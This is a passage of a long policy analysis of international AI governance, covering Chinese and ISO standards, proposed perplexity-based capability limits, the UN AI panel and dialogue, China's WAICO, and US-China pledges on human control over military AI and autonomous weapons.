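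Proposing a standard brings some influence, because the proposer usually writes the first draft and often leads the project. But other countries can reject the proposal, rewrite the text or vote it down, and companies can ignore the finished standard. The number of proposals therefore measures effort more than influence. Measuring influence would require knowing how many proposals became standards, how much of the original text survived and who uses the result.

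*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) cites a Chinese government report that China filed 505 proposals with ISO and IEC in 2025. Many of these concerned AI and the internet, but the total also covers other industries. Chinese organisations also tried to lead work on 285 international standards, significantly more than in 2024. Wong and Fedasiuk, both at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, acknowledge a debate over whether such numbers reflect real technical strength or an effort to maximise volume.

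The voting rules also make the American goal of "dominance" hard to reach, because the United States has one vote, like China, and needs other countries to agree with it. Wong and Fedasiuk think the Trump administration has treated international standards bodies as an obstacle when it should be competing in them.

### What TC260-003 requires

China has more control over standards at home. In 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published TC260-003, which describes how developers should filter training data, score a model's answers and respond to sensitive questions. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

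The test for training data is unusually precise. A developer must take 4,000 items at random from each source and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of them, or 200 items, contain "illegal and negative" information. The sample is large enough that a source with 6 per cent of such material would almost always fail and one with 4 per cent would almost always pass.

The difficulty with China's TC260-003 standard is its definition of forbidden material, which includes politics that the Communist Party dislikes as well as crime. Compliance can therefore be easy to measure without being the right thing to measure. Under the standard, companies should also suspend users who keep trying to get forbidden answers.

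### Whether Chinese rules travel with Chinese equipment

Wong and Fedasiuk argue that China's rules could spread abroad, mostly through infrastructure. If a government buys cheap Chinese equipment for its data centres and Chinese consultants advise the ministry in charge, copying China's rules becomes convenient. Chinese models would already comply with those rules, so they would sell better, which would give the next government a reason to copy the rules too.

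If a country restricted what AI models could say, an American company would have to build a special version for that country, leave the market or censor its answers. Google faced this choice in China, where it launched a censored search engine in 2006 and withdrew in 2010.

Chinese companies have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. China has also announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and is helping to translate Chinese technical standards for use in South-East Asia.

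The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The $22 billion averages about $200 million for each of the 106 countries over nine years. Wong and Fedasiuk name no country that has adopted checks on training data like those in TC260-003, and they concede that China's diplomacy may so far be more performance than substance. Tanzania has a Chinese network but still offered its start-ups American models.

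Complying with Chinese censorship would not help much in other countries either. Training a model to avoid discussing Tiananmen Square does not prepare it to avoid the topics that officials in Jakarta or Riyadh want to suppress. Governments that adopt political filters probably do so for their own reasons, and might use American equipment. China's influence is likely to be greatest in small countries with few technical staff, where a translated Chinese standard may be the only complete draft available.

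### Britain's shortcut

ISO standards typically take about three years from proposal to publication. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of task that models can handle would double ten times in that time.

Britain is trying to move faster. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that UK AISI would publish proposed international standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and he wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain hosts the G20 in November 2027. The institute warned in a letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global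 action*.

Britain has no leading AI company under purely British control, but it has perhaps the best public testing body in the world, so its proposals get heard. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) adds that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

### Limits proposed by the companies

The companies that build frontier models know the most about them and have the staff and computing power to test them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. This overlooks tests by government institutes, although those institutes also depend on invitations from the companies.

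In late 2026, the companies began to discuss using their measurements as limits. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

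Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability p that it had assigned to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity is a single number that takes little compute to measure, and developers can measure it while a model is still in training. Under a limit based on perplexity, a company would have to show its safeguards before its model could go below a set value.

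Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could still use it to improve its models.

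Comparing companies is also difficult because their models divide text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so scores per token would have to be converted to scores per character. Companies would also need to use the same test passage, one that none of them had trained on. OpenAI used its own code, which its competitors do not have, for the record it published in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

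An outside body could partly address this by keeping a test passage secret and combining perplexity with tests of finished models, as CAISI combined nine benchmarks for DeepSeek. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators in a November essay.

Finding a body that both companies and governments would trust is harder, as is getting Chinese laboratories to accept a limit that American ones had chosen. If the Chinese laboratories refused and stayed about eight months behind, they would reach the limit within a year and could publish their models' weights.

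## The United Nations AI panel and dialogue, and the organisation China founded

Chinese laboratories would be more likely to accept a limit on AI capabilities if their own government had helped to set it. The United Nations (UN) is the obvious place to negotiate one, since nearly every country is already a member. It now has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, but neither can make binding rules. China has also founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai.

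### What the General Assembly created

UN members promised the AI panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which the Biden administration supported. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, settled the details in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individual experts, not as delegates of their countries. They review existing research on what AI can do and what harm it may cause, and report once a year. Their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The closest precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports bind no government but give climate negotiators a common set of facts.

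The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation, share good practice and help close digital divides, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding law on AI and that nobody there is discussing a treaty.

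The United States let the Assembly adopt the August 2025 resolution without a vote. Four weeks later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States broke openly with the Assembly in February 2026, when it and Paraguay cast the only votes against the panel's 40 experts. The vote was 117 to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, but America's European and Asian allies voted in favour.

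The objection fits a regulator better than a panel that can only write reports. Its strongest version is that an agreed account of the risks could later become the basis for rules written largely by countries with no AI industry. The American lead in AI did not help the United States in the Assembly, where its vote counted the same as Paraguay's.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel presented its annual report on the opening morning, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

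The AI for Good summit, a large UN technology fair, brought many of the same people to the same conference centre that week. Semafor's reporter noted that Trump administration officials and the leaders of the American frontier laboratories were absent. The most prominent American chief executive there was Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, though Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented. China sent a very large delegation of officials and executives.

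Much of the Chinese effort took place in a room one floor below the main stage. There the Group of Friends of Global Governance, an alliance that China formed in 2025, let dozens of Chinese speakers address ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and other countries. The speakers offered models that anyone can download and training in how to use them. Wang Jian, the chief architect of Alibaba's cloud business, told Semafor that Chinese AI could be a "resource" for other countries, much as energy is.

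After the Dialogue, its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI. Many speakers wanted more investment to close those gaps, but the summary doesn't commit anyone to fund it. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, nevertheless consider the meeting a rare opportunity at a time when there are fewer other ways to cooperate. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

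### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments had already been meeting about AI outside the UN. A different country has hosted each summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The host chooses whom to invite and drafts a statement, which governments may sign or ignore.

| Summit | Main statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of frontier models | Signed | Signed |
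| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, testing and innovation | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spreading AI's benefits | Signed | Signed |

The United States participated enthusiastically at first. At Bletchley Park it signed a declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union, and announced its own safety institute. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The companies included the main American laboratories and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

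The Paris summit came three weeks after Trump took office. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed its statement. Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, but it complained that the text was too vague about global governance and included too little on national security.

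A year later in New Delhi, the United States joined more than 80 countries, including Britain and China, in endorsing the final declaration. This was a limited return to cooperation, because the declaration contained only voluntary initiatives, mostly about access to AI and its economic uses. Kratsios told the summit that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and he also went to promote American exports. Washington seems willing to sign texts that help to spread AI and impose no obligations on American companies. The American technological lead was large at all four summits, so the change between Seoul and Paris came from the change of president.

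### China's initiatives since 2023

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit. China wanted all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups", according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to Okolo's *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (2026), and the United States supported it.

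China used the yearly World AI Conference in Shanghai to announce its next steps. The 2024 conference issued a declaration on AI's development and safety, and the 2025 conference issued a 13-point action plan, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2026). Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new international organisation in 2025. On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai.

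President Xi Jinping opened the conference the next day, his first time attending. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he urged countries to share technology openly, keep AI under human control, respect each other's cultures and agree on common rules soon. He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", plainly a reference to American export controls. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

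### WAICO's members, votes and money

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 signatories, including eight that joined after the ceremony. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China's foreign ministry counted 38 by November. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya, Iran and Vietnam. Serbia, Belarus and Georgia are the European members. No member of the EU or of the G7 group of rich democracies has joined, and neither India nor Singapore is on SESEC's list.

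SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries contain nearly half the world's people. That estimate is slightly high. Their combined population is about 3.3 billion, or 40 per cent of the total, including 1.4 billion in China.

The agreement, which Magliveras analyses article by article, limits WAICO to civilian AI. The organisation is meant to train people, encourage open-source work, coordinate national rules and technical standards, and match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. None of these functions includes inspecting models or penalising members. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, but nobody has tried this yet.

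A Council of all the members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must be present. The Council tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, it can decide by two-thirds of those voting. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. China therefore has no formal veto, but it has other advantages because it wrote the proposal, hosts the headquarters and has far more AI to offer than any other member.

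The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, which worries Magliveras. With three members, two could hold a meeting, and he calculates that a single vote could then settle a question, though this is true only if the other member abstains, because two-thirds of two votes rounds up to two. His general point is still sound, because a body with three members would hardly be a world organisation.

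China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian government accepted it later that month by a decree that took effect on 26 November, the Russian business site Klerk.ru reports. It is unclear whether a third country has ratified it. The signatories have still held a first meeting in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

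WAICO has published no budget figure that would show its scale. Members are to pay yearly according to their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. There are ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, and WAICO can earn revenue from its projects. WAICO could therefore depend heavily on donations, and China would be the most likely large donor.

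### A gap, or a show

Okolo argues that China is filling a gap left by the United States. The Trump administration shut down the US Agency for International Development, which had run most American digital aid. A State Department programme for international AI research no longer operates, and another, run with the Atlantic Council, had held no events since November 2024. Meanwhile, China was holding workshops in Shanghai and Beijing for people from more than 40 countries.

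The timing complicates her argument. China published its initiative in 2023 and won its UN resolution in 2024, before Washington's retreat. The retreat made the Chinese offer look better, but it cannot have caused a policy that came before it. The EU is also stepping in, with €500.5 million set aside for research partnerships with Africa, far more than the $15 million and $33 million that Okolo gives for two American efforts. American funding also continues. In November 2025 the State Department offered up to $150 million to expand medical deliveries by the American drone company Zipline in Africa, on condition that African governments sign contracts worth $400 million.

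The sceptics judge China's efforts by what it has provided. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology quoted by Semafor, considers the moves symbolically important but thinks that China's AI diplomacy efforts "don't have much substance". In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová describes WAICO as mostly a container for work that China was already doing with individual countries.

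The size of Xi's pledges supports them. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, which is fewer than 30 a year for each of the other WAICO members even if nobody else received any. He also promised AI cooperation centres with six regional groups and a Chinese weather-warning system, Mazu, for 30 countries. Mazu may prove the most useful of the three, because a good storm warning can save many lives. But China could have offered all three without founding an organisation.

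Many members want computing power most. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in Shanghai for wider access to advanced models and compute, according to Caixin Global (2026), and Iran asked for much the same in Beijing. China can give away models much more easily than compute because its own laboratories are short of chips. Even its models may not remain available, since Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

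WAICO could be influential without much money. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, another of the CEIAS contributors, calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far, but adds that institutions also gain influence by training officials, setting standards and bringing the same people together year after year. Blablová expects WAICO to give China a dependable group of supporters for its positions at the UN. Thirty-eight votes out of 193 would help China, but would not be enough to win a vote on their own.

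Washington appears to take the organisation more seriously than the sceptics do. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI in June, according to The Straits Times. The draft warned them that joining Beijing's framework would exclude them from the American coalition. The department had not sent the letter at the time of the report.

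Beijing has chosen to look open instead. It invited the European Commission to join the organisation in October, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, and its ambassador in Washington invited the United States in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Neither is likely to accept, but China gives up nothing by asking, and if the United States refuses, its absence would look like its own choice.

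### Rules, tests and money so far

The summits have had the most effect, although they never had a charter or a budget. Britain set up its testing institute around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and the international network of institutes grew out of an agreement in Seoul. The tests of Kimi K3 that the British and American institutes ran together in July resulted indirectly from the summits. Companies also made promises in Seoul that outsiders can judge them against, though nobody can enforce those promises. The Paris summit launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million from governments, charities and companies.

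These gains came mainly from the first two summits, when the American government was helping. Britain might have built its institute anyway, but the network needed the American government, which had authority over most of the companies whose models the institutes wanted to test. Since the Paris summit, the summits have moved away from safety testing, and the institutes have continued it separately.

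The UN has produced the panel's report and the co-chairs' summary. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that more than 20 countries had joined a UN network for building AI skills, and that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. Any money from such a fund is still some way off. The panel may prove more useful than the Dialogue because governments without their own specialists could rely on the panel's findings when writing laws, though there is no clear example of this yet.

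WAICO does not appear to have issued a rule, tested a model or paid for a project. It is less than five months old, so this is weak evidence of failure. A better test will be whether the training places and weather systems arrive by 2031, and whether members adopt a common standard they would not have adopted otherwise.

China has had clearer success in older UN bodies that already write technical rules. According to Semafor, Chinese companies helped shape UN standards for facial recognition, which many developing countries have adopted. Beijing also led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, and all the major car-making countries backed them. Those rules concern products that manufacturers want to sell across borders, so governments had a practical reason to agree. Washington has refused to give any international body a similar role over frontier models, and neither the UN Dialogue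 nor WAICO can overcome that refusal while the strongest laboratories are American.

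## Pledges on military AI, from the American declaration of 2023 to Shenzhen in 2026

WAICO and the UN dialogue cover only civilian AI. Governments have addressed its military uses elsewhere, mostly through unenforceable pledges. The American position grew out of an internal Pentagon policy, so that policy's wording matters internationally.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, from semi-autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon may track and home in on targets by itself, but it attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

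The directive's main rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The glossary does not define this phrase. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own, and that judgment in this sense differs from control. The rule does not require a "human in the loop", someone who chooses or approves the targets. The service's *Defense Primer* adds that, contrary to many news reports, American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

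The directive still requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. The armed services must test it against opponents who adapt, and lawyers must review it. Operators must be able to understand its status and switch functions off. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces receive them.

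The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior approval, along with supervised systems that protect bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, though Congress must now be told of any waiver. The directive does not cover cyber operations or mines. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that it also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

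Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clarify the rule on human judgment. The US position, set out in a 2018 white paper quoted in the *Defense Primer*, is that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and every kind of warfare. The crew of a ship under attack from a dozen missiles has no time to approve each shot, while a commander planning a strike on a parked convoy may have hours. This is a good argument against a fixed level, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not state a level for each type of weapon.

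The directive may soon change, if it has not already. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a rushed rewrite could lead to faster fielding, shorter testing and less room for commanders to exercise judgment. By law, the secretary must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

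The Senate Armed Services Committee has moved to put the phrase about human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would also require weapons to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. If Congress passes the bill, a defence secretary could no longer drop the rule by rewriting the directive.

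### The 2023 declaration

The phrase about human judgment has been a centrepiece of the American position at the UN, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. In 2023 the State Department took the Pentagon's wider approach and offered it to other governments as the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It presented a draft in February and issued the final text on 9 November. Much of the text follows the directive closely:

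| Subject | Pentagon directive | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Proactive steps to do the same |
| Openness to checks | Methods and data that staff can audit | Methods and data that defence staff can audit |
| Testing | Well-defined uses, with tests throughout a system's life | The same |
| Misbehaviour | Ability to switch a system off | Safeguards such as the ability to switch a system off |
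| Senior officials | Approval by three officials, twice, for most autonomous weapons | Oversight of high-consequence uses |

The American rule on senior review was weakened the most in the declaration, since "oversight" could mean almost anything. Endorsing governments also promised legal reviews, training for the people who use the systems, and "appropriate care". The declaration is not legally binding and sets up no inspections. It is best understood as an attempt to make American practice the normal practice, which required little change from the United States because it already had these rules.

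By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the American declaration, but China and Russia had not. It therefore mostly committed America's friends, at least morally, to practices the Pentagon said it already followed.

Washington does not appear to have withdrawn the declaration, but it shows little sign of still promoting it. The newest count of endorsers in the Congressional Research Service's primer, updated in March 2026, dates from November 2024. The June memorandum does not mention the declaration and refers to engagement with allies only as a way to counter threats from foreign AI.

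### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Unlike the American declaration, they included China from the start.

| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
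| A Coruña, February 2026 | Statement of 20 principles | 35 of 85 countries attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

None of the texts is binding. The call to action at The Hague was so general that few governments had a reason to refuse it. The Seoul blueprint was more detailed. The 20 principles from A Coruña included human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. They also encouraged governments to share information about how they oversee these weapons, where national security allows. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine were among the 35 countries that signed at A Coruña.

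At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would like everyone to accept limits but fears accepting them alone. The dilemma is real, but it does not explain the American refusal very well. The principles were close to what Washington had asked other governments to endorse in 2023, and the Pentagon's own directive was stricter on several points. However, the government had changed, and the Trump administration rejected international governance of AI in general.

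China's choices are harder to explain. It endorsed the vaguest text but declined the more detailed ones, and has said little in public about why. Chinese officials usually argue that such rules belong in the UN, where China has more support, but its choices are also consistent with wanting to keep its own options open.

### Lima, November 2024

Two months after China declined the Seoul blueprint, Xi Jinping and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary made the same point. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* reports that China had never said this before. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the statement an important first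 step.

This is the clearest of the understandings between the two countries. It concerns a single decision that only a few people in each country can make, and both governments described it in nearly the same words. It also required little of either side, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. It was still notable because China had long resisted talks on nuclear arms. The Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030, while the United States had 1,770 deployed.

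The wording leaves a gap, because "the decision to use" nuclear weapons does not include the information that leads to it. A president who orders a launch because an AI system has wrongly reported incoming missiles controls the decision only in a limited sense. The State Department's draft declaration of February 2023 covered this gap by calling for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The final version in November dropped the clause.

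The Biden administration put a similar rule into guidance for American agencies in October 2024. That rule, which went further than the Lima statement, has probably lapsed, because Trump's June memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum on AI and national security and its "associated guidance". Congress had separately adopted a policy that people must carry out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons, and nothing suggests that the Trump administration wants to change this in practice.

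### Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi met for three days in Washington in September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

These are agreements about procedure. A communication channel could prevent an accidental war, though it restricts no weapons. If a software fault caused an American drone boat to fire on a Chinese vessel, quickly explaining the fault to someone who expected the call might do more to prevent a war than a statement of principles. This would work only if the Chinese officials believed the explanation.

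Trump immediately told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to others. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above the seven or eight months in most estimates.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC what they had agreed. He used "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The Straits Times carried his remarks, which contain three different promises:

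- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- No major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

The promise about "any military decisions" would cover even a drone choosing between two trucks. The promise about "major military actions" leaves out small ones, and most uses of autonomous weapons so far have been small. The promise about launching an operation could leave everything after the launch to machines. Bessent used all three wordings in one interview, so he was probably not reciting an agreed text.

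The Chinese account differs. According to the news agency Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". The statement does not mention armed forces or weapons, or anything Trump accepted. In his Shanghai speech in July, Xi had already urged countries to keep AI under human control, so the phrase committed him to nothing new.

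Trump's account was vaguer still. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article, quotes him as saying the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Voice of America reported that the agreement on military decisions appeared in no written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. Nor have they said which operations count as major.

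The two accounts are compatible. Xi may well have agreed in conversation to what Bessent described, and Beijing may have preferred a general phrase in public. But if a Chinese drone swarm one day picked its own targets, Washington could cite only Bessent's television interview as evidence of a pledge.

### One strike and three kinds of approval

Much depends on what it means for a person to be "involved". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) offers a useful case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. Suppose that there are 12 tanks and 12 drones. A person could approve this strike in at least three ways:

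| Approval | What the person decides | What the drones decide | Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | To destroy enemy tanks in the valley over the next two days | Which vehicles are enemy tanks, and when to attack them | Autonomous |
| Target list | To attack the 12 tanks the scouts saw | Whether a vehicle is one of the 12 | Semi-autonomous |
| Each attack | Whether to hit the vehicle on the screen | How to reach it | Semi-autonomous |

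All three involve a human, and Bessent's promise about launching operations would permit any of them. A strict reading of his promise about "any military decisions" would permit only the one in which a human approves each attack.

While the swarm is in the air, the tanks scatter for cover, and one drone finds a tank beside a farmhouse. Under campaign approval, the drone attacks if it recognises an enemy tank. With a target list, it must judge whether this tank belongs to the original formation, which may be impossible to tell. The directive excludes a general class of target, such as one model of tank, from the term "specific target group", but it does not settle how to treat a specific group that has broken up. If the strike is unlawful, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original list would be responsible, according to Just Security.

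Having a person approve each attack handles the farmhouse case best, because the person can see the farmhouse in the picture. But it requires someone watching and a radio link that the enemy may jam, which is the main military argument for autonomy. Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 combined human approval with autonomy. Operators chose the targets on their screens, but if the drones lost the signal, they could keep flying, pick out their targets and explode on impact.

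A hypothetical example illustrates how much the extra approval can help. If each drone picks the wrong target one time in 20, and the errors are independent, a swarm of 12 will make at least one mistake in about 46 per cent of strikes. If an operator catches four errors out of five, that falls to about 11 per cent. The benefit depends on the operator having time to check each target. In the Iran war, a Pentagon system that used xAI's Grok model supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or one every 2.9 minutes. Ten teams sharing that work around the clock would have had just under half an hour for each target, while a single team would have been approving whatever the system proposed.

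An outsider can rarely tell which kind of approval a force is using. Anduril, an American weapons company, makes drones that could apparently find and attack targets unaided, though its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision. A change of policy could remove the operator without changing the drone's appearance, so satellites, which can count missile silos, would be little help in checking the Shenzhen promise.

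### What the Pentagon is building

Before Shenzhen, American military doctrine was already moving away from human approval of each attack. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without announcing the change. The revised document describes a current practice in which humans initiate actions and future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

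The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI and leaves commanders responsible for what their forces do. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, because the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present.

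On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would put the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo dated 30 November, eleven days after Shenzhen, and describes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a choice of commander, and the command is to begin operating on 1 October 2027. The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones.

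The command is still a proposal. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress, but that the Senate must confirm its commander. Vincent reports that a new command needs legislation. The two accounts may be describing different parts of the plan, since the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants probably do need a law. According to the memo, Hegseth could delegate some existing powers if Congress did not act. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed its own version, with more limited purchasing powers.

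None of this violates the looser readings of the Shenzhen understanding. A remotely piloted drone has a person in charge throughout, and a general could still launch every operation in a command with thousands of autonomous drones. The plan would be hard to carry out under the strict reading of "any military decisions", because large numbers of cheap drones are most useful when each one does not need a person watching it.

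Oversight has not kept up. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the department's 2021 guidelines. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Separately, the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

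### The dispute with Anthropic

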